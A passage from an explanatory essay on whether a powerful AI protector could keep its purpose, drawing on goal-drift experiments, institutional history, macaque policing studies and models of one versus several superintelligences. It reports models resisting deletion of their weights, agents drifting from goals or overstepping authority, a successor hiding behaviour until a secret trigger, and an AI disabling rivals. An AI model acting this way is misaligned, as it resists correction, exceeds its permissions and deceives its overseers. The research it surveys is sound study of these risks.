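*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes an exception: an agent may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without serving all of its goals taken together. The same is true of preserving goals. If Dov wants to stop theft and also to respect the farmers' votes, and they vote to change his job, keeping his goals as they are serves the first aim at the expense of the second.

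Present-day AI systems don't guard their goals automatically. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, with no preferences or value judgments included. Versions that had learned "I am my weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Versions that had learned "I am my goal" rejected a replacement of the goal only 8 points more often. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about scenarios, so the results may not predict what a model would do if it could act. But they suggest that a machine may defend whatever it has learned to regard as itself, which could be its hardware or its family of models instead of its purpose.

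### Where the argument stops

An agent can preserve a goal only if the goal is definite enough. "Keep the farmers safe" could mean guarding the barns or locking everybody indoors, and Dov could move from one reading to the other without giving up anything he would recognise as his goal. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) raises a related worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Such a system might store its goals in a formula, separate from everything else it knows. But humans seem to store their values as a jumble of intuitions and habits of thought, and if AGI does too, learning new facts could shift its values as a side effect.

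An agent may also revise the concepts it uses to state its goals. Suppose a medieval Dov has sworn to protect the farmers' souls, and later concludes that there are no souls. He could drop the goal, or protect their minds or their good character instead, and his oath doesn't settle which. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper. A machine whose job is to protect "people" might have one if somebody made a partial copy of a human mind, because it would have to decide whether the copy was a person.

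A human Dov will die, and a machine will probably want to replace itself with something better. Either would want a successor with the same purpose, but could ensure this only as far as it could check the successor. A cleverer successor might recognise when it is being tested. It might also behave well until it receives a signal that the testers can't produce, such as the factors of a certain enormous number, which are easy to verify but practically impossible to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers, using many testers at once, and reading the system's internal computations directly. The checks have to be very good because small risks accumulate over many handovers. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving the purpose, the chance that it survives 69 handovers is only about 50%.

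Finally, a population of agents can drift even if every agent guards its goals perfectly, because agents with some goals grow faster than agents with others. The economist Sylvain Chassang (2026) studied this in *Interactive Alignment* by simulating a valley where language models ran 100 farms, each following a short written constitution. Hops farms and barley farms had to trade to make beer. Each farm then decided how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Every round, 40 farms died, and the farms that had invested most were the most likely to take over the empty places and pass on their constitutions. The farms also revised their constitutions during the simulation.

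Under these rules, a farm that gives away half its beer grows half as fast as one that keeps it all. If each generation completely replaced the last, the descendants of one selfish farm among a thousand would be the majority after ten generations.

Chassang tried four constitutions, with ten runs of 100 rounds each:

| Starting constitution | Share of beer that went to humans |
|---|---|
| Give half, trade with anyone | 14% |
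| Give half, refuse to trade with farms that don't give | 22% |
| The same, and also refuse farms that aren't choosy about partners | 27% |
| The same, but relax both the giving and the refusals when few others give | 33% |

Refusing to trade helps only while the refusers are common. In a simple version of Chassang's model, let *u* be the fraction of selfish farms. Enforcers give away half their beer and trade only with each other, so they grow in proportion to 0.5 × (1 − *u*). Selfish farms find partners only among themselves, so they grow in proportion to *u*. The enforcers outgrow them only if

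0.5 × (1 − *u*) > *u*

which means that *u* has to be below one-third. Once the selfish farms pass that point, the enforcers' principles speed up their own decline. The fourth constitution did best because its followers stopped making such large sacrifices when they were losing. Even so, giving declined over time under all four, and under the first three it fell to about 6% by the last twenty rounds. The constitutions rarely turned openly selfish. Farms weakened the promise to humans, added conditions to it, or crowded it out with notes about which seeds grew best.

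The simulation uses very high death and mutation rates to make drift fast, so its timescale means little for real institutions. A single protector with no rivals would also escape outside competition, but competition among its own copies could still cause a version of the problem if it gave more resources to whichever got the most done. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulations of selection across generations of AI models. Even small random changes between generations gave deceptive beliefs a foothold, and no single countermeasure was enough.

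### Could a purpose last for a million years?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would still make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They begin by explaining why earlier institutions didn't last.

Some regimes fell to foreign powers. Nazi Germany, which was meant to last a thousand years, was defeated after twelve. Others changed when their leaders died. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and the old religion gradually came back after his death. New technology can also favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups with more hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Rulers have also always needed soldiers and officials, who can turn against them.

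A world government run by AGI would have no foreigners to fear, at least on Earth. Its staff wouldn't age, and it could build them to share its goal, so a coup would find no recruits. New inventions might still favour new values, but an institution that was already far stronger than everyone else could survive that. (Ageing may matter less than one would think. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, according to which the average dictator would last only about four more years if nobody aged.)

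The institution would also need an exact record of its purpose. A written record would leave too much out, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. But a future institution could store whole minds, such as detailed computer copies of its founders' brains or an AI that had talked through many hard cases with them. When a new dilemma came up, it could start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. The fresh copy's goals would have had no time to drift. Because the AI systems that do the daily work could drift, the institution could reset them often and have less experienced copies approve what they do. Finnveden and colleagues admit that treating AI systems this way might be very wrong if they can suffer.

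All of this assumes that people can make AGI pursue the intended goal, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues expect that it is possible with enough time and effort, partly because their institution needs only an easy version of the task. Human-level AI would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive, because the institution could ban faster, less trustworthy rivals. The founders might also accept a machine that mostly shared their values, since their own grandchildren would not fully share them either.

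Those points are reasonable for a human-level bureaucracy that already rules the world, but they are less reassuring for a protector far more intelligent than the people who have to check it. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by refusing to consider any argument that might unsettle its systems and by stopping philosophical and technological progress altogether. Even a confused set of values could last a very long time if nobody was allowed to think about it. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't identify and rule out every source of drift.

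### The arithmetic of small yearly risks

A protector that lasts has to avoid failure every year, just as Dov had to block every one of 1,000 attempted violations, and the arithmetic is the same. If the risk is 0.1% a year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is again about 37%. The chance of lasting a million years is a decimal point followed by more than 400 zeros before the first other digit. Even a yearly risk of one in a million leaves only a 37% chance over a million years:

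| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% |

These figures depend on the risk staying the same. If it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, it adds up to about 0.1 over the first century, 0.05 over the second and 0.025 over the third, and the total never exceeds about 0.2. The chance of lasting forever is then about 82%. So a protector doesn't have to be nearly perfect at the start if it becomes more reliable quickly enough. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could become stable in roughly this way, by securing a few decades and then using those decades to secure the next few centuries.

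Nobody could confirm such low failure rates just by watching a protector. If it has run for *n* years without failing, an observer can be 95% confident only that its yearly risk of failure is below about 3/*n*. After a century, that limit is about 3%. Showing that the yearly risk is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million years. A million copies in realistic simulations could supply that much experience in 300 simulated years each, but only if the simulations included whatever would eventually make the real protector fail.

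The farmers would therefore have to rely on an argument about how the machine works, and that argument may be wrong. Suppose the design would fail once in 100 million years if their argument is right, but they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that raises the risk to 0.1% a year. The chance that the machine protects them for a million years is then about 89%. Making the good design even safer would hardly raise that figure, so to improve it they would have to become surer that there is no hidden flaw.

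### Copies and the flaws they share

Redundancy deals very well with random damage. Suppose that Dov's rulebook exists as a computer file, and that any given letter in it has a 1% chance of getting corrupted each year. If he keeps three copies and goes by the majority, a letter comes out wrong only when at least two copies of it fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Keeping three copies and trusting the majority reduces the chance of error from 1% to 0.03%, and keeping five reduces it to about 0.001%. Dov has to compare the copies regularly and repair any that differ from the majority, or damage will build up in all of them. As long as he does, each extra copy multiplies the reliability and requires few extra resources. Computation can be protected the same way, by having several machines carry out each step and pass on the most common answer. Engineers already have codes that are much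 more efficient than simple copying. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that random hardware errors would not prevent a purpose from being stored for billions of years.

The calculation requires the errors to be independent. A meteor that hits the building destroys every copy inside it, so the copies should be far apart. But distance doesn't help with a mistake in the text. If the rulebook defines slavery badly, every copy contains the same bad definition, and a majority vote won't correct it.

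Suppose each copy of a machine has a 1% chance of misjudging a case independently of the others, and a 0.1% chance of meeting a case that all of them misjudge. If three copies decide by majority vote, the total risk of a wrong verdict is about 0.13%. With five it is about 0.101%, and with a thousand it is still 0.1%. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the copies different experiences before they vote and presenting the case to them in different ways. This should catch mistakes that depend on experience or on the order of the arguments, but fewer of the mistakes that all the copies acquired in training. Judges built by different people using different methods would be better for those, although they would also disagree about cases that the founders thought were clear.

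### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have begun to measure drift in language models that act as agents. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models act as fund managers in a simulated stock market. The models' initial instructions were either to make as much profit as possible or to keep the portfolio companies' carbon emissions low. The models then received news stories and emails that argued for the other goal but did not order them to switch. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how much less of its money the agent put into shares that fit its original goal than it did without this pressure.

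All four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling a model that the goal it was given was its only goal significantly reduced the drift in every case.

Another test is closer to Dov's situation. The models had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions, much like imposing a curfew until the bandits have gone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal almost perfectly, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The models were worse at selling the shares they should no longer hold than at buying the right new ones. A protector with the same weakness would stop making new emergency rules when the emergency ended, but would leave the old ones in force.

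To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so it wasn't simply caused by the instructions being far back in the text. When the researchers filled the record with examples of the model giving nonsensical replies, drift rose with the number of examples. The models seem to have been copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

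Newer models do better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran it with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found practically no drift over 30 rounds. They also had these models take over for ten more rounds from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted during the first 30. Several read its record and continued in the same direction, while others recognised the right goal but still failed to sell the wrong shares. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the stock-market tests. Most models recovered well when sorting a queue of patients in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends considerably on the task. Still, a sound successor can start to drift after reading its predecessor's record, which is a reason to give it the founding document and withhold the record.

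Drift can also go towards values that most people would approve of. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave programming agents a rule to follow over 12 tasks, and put comments in the code that argued against it. One rule was to put speed ahead of an extra security check. GPT-5 mini broke it more and more often, and by the ninth task was breaking it in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted at all. A protector whose instructions are to leave people free, but whose training taught it to care most about safety, might drift in the same way, from guarding barns to closing taverns. (The drift isn't always towards caution. Another model, Grok Code Fast 1, sometimes stopped making user data anonymous when the comments said that the full records were more useful.)

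Some drift is just forgetting. Agents that work for a long time have to summarise their earlier records to save space, and the summary may leave out a standing rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on tasks of this kind. None of them broke a rule while its full text was still available to them. After a summary, they broke rules 30% of the time overall, with a rate of 38% when the summary had left the rule out and zero when it had kept it. Saving the exact text of the rule and restoring it after every summary brought violations down to zero with almost no overhead. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for a company's own arbitrary rules, but by only 6 for things the models' training had already taught them to refuse, such as destroying a live database. If the same holds for a protector, local agreements like the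 one about the tavern would be the first it stopped keeping.

More capable agents don't seem to show more restraint. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 models. The models that were best at their tasks also overstepped their authority most often, in 43% to 61% of runs, usually by looking at data they had no permission to use. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping. Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to be tempting, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. The rates also measure overreach within a single task, not a change of goals over years. But Dov's slide from barns to taverns began with the same kind of helpful overreach.

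These results are not a reliable guide to whether a superintelligent protector would keep its purpose. The goals were instructions given at the start, whereas a protector's purpose would presumably come from its training, which may make it much firmer. The longest runs simulated a career in finance but contained only about a hundred thousand words of text. There were also too few runs to establish the reliability the farmers need. Ten runs without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26%. The experiments are more useful for finding ways that agents lose their purpose, some of which are easy to fix.

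### Fixed too early or open to corruption

A protector whose goals never changed would also keep all its founders' mistakes. The United States Constitution, drafted in 1787, barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that clause until then. If the delegates had left out the date and given the text to a perfect enforcer, that enforcer might still be protecting the slave trade today. The founders of a superintelligent protector will probably be wrong about something too. They may leave out some beings who can suffer, such as animals or digital minds, or overlook a kind of harm that their descendants will find obvious.

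So the farmers should be able to correct the protector's purpose. But any procedure that lets Ada correct a mistake also lets Ben try to introduce one. He can bribe or frighten voters, or make up clever arguments. A superintelligence could do the same far more skilfully if it wanted to change its own purpose.

A test that tells drift from learning would help. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs of drift. The protector's new aims may plainly contradict the original statement of its purpose. An earlier, less informed version of the protector may be sure, after hearing a fair summary, that the new version has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken. Or the new conclusion may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the protector heard the arguments. The first two signs would catch a good deal of real drift, but they would also have blocked some of the best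 changes in history. For example, a slave-owner in 1700 might well have thought that a better-informed version of himself who freed all his slaves had gone mad. The third sign seems the safest to use.

**Amendment procedures.** Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The farmers might require a large majority in two votes held twenty years apart. If the valley is in a panic one year out of ten, and no panic lasts for twenty years, the chance that both votes fall during a panic is only 1%. But the slaves would have to wait at least twenty years for their freedom. The procedure also doesn't settle who gets a vote, and the people the founders forgot usually won't have one. Finally, a protector with orders to stay in power, obey the people and leave their opinions alone can't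 follow all three once the people want to replace it.

**Delayed decisions.** The farmers could start by making very few decisions permanent. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed that humanity make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time, perhaps many centuries, deciding what to do with the future. A protector that only prevents violence could guard this "long reflection" without deciding how it should end. However, anyone who suffers under the present rules has to keep suffering in the meantime. The delay can also end early. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that some faction locks in its own values, the chance that this happens within 1,000 years is about 63%.

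Some people would speed things up by having a superintelligence work out what everyone would want after much longer thought, and act on that. Ada might not recognise herself in a version of her that had been thinking for a thousand years, or want to live by its conclusions. A more modest proposal is for the superintelligence only to warn her when she was about to do something she would certainly regret.

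**Expiry dates.** Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. An expiry date is a good remedy for the weakness that Arike and colleagues found, because a curfew with one ends without anyone having to act. But it is a bad idea for the ban on violence itself, because if the farmers know that Dov's protection will lapse at midnight, each of them has Hobbes's reason to strike first as soon as it does. A protector that doesn't want to leave can also ignore the date, like any other promise, unless its builders made it unable to.

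These devices suit different parts of the protector's job, so the farmers could combine them. They could let emergency powers expire, make the basic ban on violence very hard to repeal, and make the list of protected parties easier to extend than to shorten. A simple majority could then add the oxen, for example, while removing anyone would take a nearly unanimous vote. That would make the worst mistake, leaving someone out, the easiest to correct. But Ben could exploit this by making a thousand copies of himself and persuading the valley to give each of them a vote, because the copies could then block any attempt to take the votes away.

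## Is protection more reliable with one dominant power or with several?

Dov has been alone on his hill so far. The farmers' position would be different if Eva, who is about as strong, lived on the opposite hill, or if the farmers could overpower him by joining forces. Powerful machines might likewise leave the world with one dominant protector, several of comparable strength, or a coalition of weaker agents that keeps the strongest in check.

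### All the eggs in one basket

A single protector can solve problems that several independent powers may be unable to solve, however sensible each of them is. Bostrom's main argument for a singleton was that it could solve such problems. If Dov and Eva are afraid of each other, both will spend grain on cannon, and the farmers will be poorer even if nobody ever fires one. Besides arms races, Bostrom mentioned a race to colonise space, in which the competitors might use up resources that everyone could have shared. He also worried that where many agents compete, the ones that spread fastest take over, even if nobody likes the result. The selfish farms took over in this way in Chassang's simulation. A singleton could change the conditions so that other traits spread instead.

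Bostrom also thought that a singleton could prevent one state or small group from using a technological lead to harm everyone else, or to take an enormous share of the world's resources. He acknowledged that a group with such a lead might well become the singleton, but answered that a singleton that people had set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

His main objection was that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a state goes bad, its neighbours limit the damage, but a singleton would have no neighbours. If a state ruins its economy, for example, others overtake it and may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, inventions arrive gradually from abroad, and a flourishing country next door may inspire a reform or a revolution.

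Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within its borders to reduce this danger. That would help with honest mistakes. If Dov tried different rules in two villages and let people move between them, he would soon find out which rules they could stand. It would help much less if Dov turned bad, because he could close the road between the villages.

### Monkeys that break up fights

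The closest thing to an experiment on removing a protector is a study of monkeys. In a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques in the US state of Georgia, a few animals policed the rest by stepping into fights without taking sides. They stood between the opponents, threatened both at once, or just walked up to them.

*Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species* (Flack, de Waal and Krakauer, 2005) reports 447 impartial interventions in fights over 156 hours. In 189 cases (42%), the fight stopped or became milder. Interveners met aggression in 37 cases (about 8%), compared with 14% when they took sides. Three high-ranking males and the top-ranking female carried out nearly three-quarters of the successful interventions.

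The researchers measured a macaque's power by counting how often others silently bared their teeth at it in peaceful moments, a signal that they would give way in a fight. An animal scored higher if it received more of these signals and if they came evenly from many group members, so the score measures how widely the group agrees that an animal can use force successfully. Most animals had low scores, but the highest was about 1,100, compared with an average of 81. Among the 12 animals with above-average scores, the score predicted very well how successful an animal's policing was and how little aggression it met. Among the remaining animals, it predicted hardly anything. The result for the top 12 depends heavily on the one highest-scoring male.

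Flack and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of fighting and policing, which assumes that a larger gap in power makes a fight less likely but more harmful. As power becomes more unequal in the model, the average harm from fighting first rises and then falls. It falls partly because the strongest animals can stop fights easily. If something similar holds for other agents, a world that moves from rough equality towards one dominant protector would pass through a dangerous middle stage.

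The experiment itself appears in Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*. On a random day every two weeks, they kept the three policing males indoors for ten hours, where the males could still see and hear the group. The top female stayed outside, because removing her might have upset the ranking among the females. These were some of the differences:

| Average per animal | Males present | Males away |
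|---|---|---|
| Rate of aggression when intervening in others' fights | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Intensity of that aggression | 3.13 | 3.57 |
| Rate of joining another intervener's attack | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Share of fights followed by friendly contact | 25% | 17% |
| Rate of grooming received | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The monkeys also bit each other more and played less. No other monkeys policed more to make up for the missing males. When vets permanently removed a sick, low-ranking female, the group showed none of these effects.

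The total number of fights barely changed, at about 7.3 an hour without the males and 7.1 with them (although the first figure leaves out any fights the three males would have had themselves). But with the males present, fights were less severe and the animals made up better afterwards. Effective interventions had occurred in fewer than a fifth of all fights, so much of the benefit probably came from the others knowing that the males were there, a form of deterrence that took the males very little effort.

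Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, used the same experiment to study who spent time with whom. They deleted the three males from the records of ordinary days and compared the remaining interactions with those on days when the males were away. When the males were away, the other monkeys had fewer grooming and play partners and mixed less across the group. Policing seems to have made it safer to deal with animals outside one's own clique. But the experiment covered only one captive group, and the absences were short. Over a month, other animals might have taken over the policing, or the group might have split.

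Later studies found policing in other primates. Beisner and McCowan (2013), in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, watched seven captive groups of rhesus macaques, a species in which researchers had expected power to be too evenly spread for any animal to police others at little risk to itself. Interveners who took no side met aggression in only 3 of 440 cases, and groups where they succeeded more often in stopping large fights had fewer wounds. Intervening didn't improve an animal's chances of mating with those it had separated, so there was no obvious selfish reward.

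Severe aggression was less common in groups where animals more often successfully backed unrelated monkeys in large fights, and wounding was more common where they more often backed dominant relatives. This fits what one would expect of a protector who plays favourites. But the study was observational and covered only seven groups, and calm groups may be easier to police. *Social power, conflict policing, and the role of subordination signals* reports that power among rhesus macaques is very unequal, contrary to the expectation that it is evenly spread, and that the more powerful animals do more of the policing.

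*Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues, 2012) reports that two males in a Swiss zoo group of 11 chimpanzees policed 69 of 438 conflicts (16%). They stopped 60 of those 69 conflicts immediately and met with aggression only once. In three other zoo groups, chimpanzees policed between 0% and 6% of conflicts, mostly when the ranking was unsettled. So even among chimpanzees, having a powerful animal around doesn't guarantee much protection.

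All these protectors were vulnerable to the animals they protected. During the Swiss study, the top male, Ces, lost his position to a younger male called Dig. Ces continued policing afterwards, and the two rivals intervened together in eight fights and stopped them all. In the macaque group, the top male had about 28% of the group's total power score. Such scores may not add up, but if they do, the others together had about two and a half times his power. These studies therefore provide evidence about protectors who are much stronger than any other individual but weaker than the group. None of them includes a protector like Dov, who is stronger than everyone else put together. The macaque experiments also measured fighting and friendship, but not how much the policing males took for themselves.

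### When the weak can check the strong

Groups of people have often deliberately kept their strongest members in check. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, in which the others band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Weapons make this easier, because a small person with a pistol can kill a very large one.

Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which many AIs, with human help, would hand some of their power to a collective in return for protection and order. The collective would stop any one of them from seizing control. He admits that this would work less well if power were very unequally distributed, and that it would be useless if one agent had more power than all the rest combined. He also points out that AIs might have few weaknesses that others could exploit with weapons.

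To see what a coalition needs, suppose that power simply adds up and the larger total wins. Dov has a power of 10. If Ada, Ben and Cai have 4, 3 and 2, they can't check him even when they all join forces:

4 + 3 + 2 = 9 < 10

If they have 4, 4 and 3, they can:

4 + 4 + 3 = 11 > 10

But in the second case all three have to join, since any two of them have at most 8. Cai is the weakest but just as indispensable as the others. Dov only has to bribe or frighten one of them.

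They may also fail to act because each doubts the others. Suppose overthrowing Dov is worth 10 sacks to each farmer, and anyone who joins a failed revolt loses 10. Ada should join only if she thinks the chance that both Ben and Cai will join is above 50%. If she thinks each is 70% likely to join, the chance that both will is only 49%, so she stays at home. If Ben and Cai think the same way, there is no revolt, although all three would have gained from one.

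A coalition with members to spare is much more reliable. If twenty farmers have a power of 1 each, any 11 of them can outweigh Dov. If each has a 70% chance of turning up, independently of the others, they succeed about 95% of the time. But each farmer may leave the work to the rest, which is how Olson explained why large societies don't keep order by agreement.

These examples suggest that a protector should be strong enough to stop some of the protected parties from robbing others, but weaker than all of them combined. If the farmers have powers of 4, 4 and 3, and Dov has 10, he can stop any two from robbing the third, and all three together can still stop him. This is close to what the farmers want, and it is roughly the position of a policing macaque. The range of suitable strengths widens as the number of protected parties grows. Among 100 farmers with a power of 1 each, a protector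 with a power of 50 can defeat a gang of 49 by himself, or a gang of 74 if the other 26 farmers help him. The farmers together have twice his power, so they can stop him if he turns on them.

A superintelligence strong enough to stop every human attempt to build a superweapon would probably be far above this range. The coalition could bring it within range only by including other AIs, and humans would then depend on those AIs too. Hendrycks concedes that helping AIs cooperate would be catastrophic if they colluded against people. He therefore wants the Leviathan to depend on humans in some way, as corals depend on the algae inside them, but acknowledges that humans have little to offer advanced AIs. He still finds it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less risky than one very powerful AI, and wants people to build the technical means for such cooperation early, because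 security is hard to add to a system later.

### Peace without protection

Agents may live in peace even if nobody can check the strongest one and it doesn't police the others. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes an economy with no property rights, only a ranking by strength that everybody knows. Anyone can take anything from anyone weaker, and loses nothing by doing so. The economy is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything more that they are able to take. Letting the agents choose in order of strength, strongest first, produces such an equilibrium.

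Suppose there are 100 sacks of grain. Dov can use at most 60, Ada 25, and Ben and Cai 20 each. If Dov is the strongest, followed by Ada, Ben and then Cai, Dov takes 60, Ada takes 25, Ben gets the remaining 15, and Cai gets nothing. Nobody fights, because everyone knows who would win. Under fairly standard assumptions, the outcome is also what economists call efficient, meaning that no other division would make anyone better off without making somebody else worse off. Such efficiency is a standard argument for free markets, and Piccione and Rubinstein partly wanted to expose the rhetoric behind that argument.

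For Cai, the jungle is perfectly peaceful and offers no protection at all. Anything the weak do get, they owe to the limited appetites of the strong. A human can eat only so much, but a machine that can turn everything into paperclips would take all 100 sacks. The basic model also leaves out two things that might help Cai. It ignores production, so Dov has no reason to leave the farmers enough to make planting worthwhile. And it doesn't allow coalitions. (In the original version, agents rob only one weaker agent at a time. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* lets them rob several at once, and its analysis again leads to the division in which the strongest choose first.)

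In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans used the jungle model to argue that a powerful AI might restrain itself. In his example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips starts with no power to take anything. By assumption, it can gain that power only by switching on a second AI that specialises in accumulating it. The paperclip AI couldn't control this second AI any more than humans can control their own creation. The second AI would be stronger, have a different goal and want everything for itself, so it would take all the paperclip AI's materials. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it never switches the second AI on and has to trade for what it needs. It may still create AIs that do research, because they have no power to take from it.

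Gans argues that a weaker AI could not rely on ordering a stronger one to seize resources and hand them over. In his view, the stronger AI could never be completely sure it had enough power, so it might keep accumulating more and never hand over what the weaker one needs.

The argument works only if the AI is very pessimistic about controlling a helper machine. Suppose the AI can make 100 paperclips by trading, 1,000 with an obedient helper, and none if the helper rebels. It should switch the helper on if it thinks the helper is more than 10% likely to obey. A superintelligence might be much better than humans at making other machines obey. Gans also acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly without changing its goals.

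Even if the argument works, it leaves the farmers without a protector. An AI deterred from acquiring power can't rob Ada, but it also can't stop Ben from robbing her. Dov has the same difficulty if he needs strong constables, because he has to be confident that they won't turn on him. Without that confidence, he stays too weak to rob the farmers or to protect them from each other.

### Rivals on the next hill

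If the farmers are too weak to check Dov, perhaps Eva can. She is strong enough to resist him, and anyone he mistreats can move to her side of the valley. In Thompson's model, even a purely selfish ruler takes less when people can leave. But Ben can also flee to Eva's side after emptying Ada's barn. Dov and Eva could make his escape much harder by agreeing to return each other's thieves, but they could then use the same agreement to return farmers who had only fled high taxes.

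Rival rulers have a strong motive to agree not to take in each other's farmers. In the earlier tax example, a selfish ruler collected 40 sacks a year. If competition for farmers pushed the tax rate down from 40% to 10%, he would collect only 17.5, so two such rulers would each gain 22.5 sacks a year from the agreement. Five rulers would find it harder to keep the agreement, because any of them could gain by quietly letting a few families in.

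Protectors can also quarrel over the people they protect. Nozick considered what would happen if two people in a dispute belonged to different protection agencies that took opposite sides. The agencies might fight until one regularly won, and the loser's customers would then move to the winner. Each agency might come to dominate a separate territory. Or, if neither could win, they might tire of the losses and agree on a common court. He thought that in each case almost everyone in an area would end up under a single system. If he is right, it may be hard to keep several protectors in one place for long.

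If Dov and Eva are too afraid to fight each other, they may use the farmers as proxies. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided open war with each other, but they armed opposite sides in Angola and Afghanistan. Dov might likewise give Ben weapons to use against farmers on Eva's side. A lone protector has no rival to weaken in this way, but two protectors may cause some of the attacks that the farmers wanted them to prevent.

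### How numbers change the odds

Suppose that each protector has a 5% chance of going bad, independently of the others. With one protector, the risk of disaster is 5%. With five, the chance that at least one goes bad is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

If a single bad protector is enough to cause a disaster, having five protectors is more than four times as dangerous as having one. But if the good protectors can contain one or two bad ones, so that a disaster takes three, the risk with five falls to about 0.1%, less than one-fortieth of the risk with one.

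The reliability of protection depends less on the number of protectors than on what one of them can do alone. A protector that can release a deadly plague could destroy the agents under its protection without any allies, whereas having to conquer their territory bit by bit would give the other protectors time to respond.

Shared flaws would remove much of the benefit of having several protectors, as they do when copies of one machine vote on a result. If each of five protectors has a 5% chance of being bad, and a disaster takes three bad ones, the risk of disaster is about 0.1% when they fail independently. It rises to about 1.1% if one percentage point of each protector's 5% comes from a mistake that all five share.

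The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has only a 10% chance of sharing human values. If there were only one, humanity would have a 10% chance of a good outcome. They think a large population of them would probably be safer, because about a tenth would share human values. Humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

Whether they are right depends on how many friendly protectors humans need. For five independent protectors, the chances of disaster are:

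| Chance that each protector is bad | One protector | Five, if one bad one is enough | Five, if it takes three | Five, if it takes all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 0.1% | almost zero |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | 99% | 59% |

If each protector has a 90% chance of being bad, five protectors are much better than one when a single good protector is enough to save the weak, but worse than one when it takes three. When protection depends on a majority being good, having several protectors helps only if each is more likely to be good than bad.

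Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recognise that several superintelligences might fight each other for a long time, and that humanity could become a "civilian casualty". They still tentatively prefer several to one, but concede that gambling on one could be safer if lasting conflict is likely enough. That seems right, and it is a large concession because nobody has a good estimate of how likely such conflict would be.

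### Would there be one superintelligence or many?

The farmers may not get to choose how many protectors they have. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein analyse the question as a race between attack and defence. The first powerful AI has a reason to disable any other that could interfere with its plans, and the second has a reason to prepare for this. Let

- L be how far the second AI lags behind the first,
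- A be the time the first needs to prepare and carry out an attack,
- D be the time the second needs to prepare a defence.

If both take equally long to develop, the attack comes before the defence is ready, and only one AI is left in control, when

A < L + D

If the second AI is 60 days behind the first, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the first AI wins easily. If the lag is only 15 days and an attack takes 30, the 3-day defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. The speed of development makes no difference in this model, as long as it is the same for both. A long lag can be fatal even when defence is much quicker than attack, because the second AI may still be in development when the attack comes.

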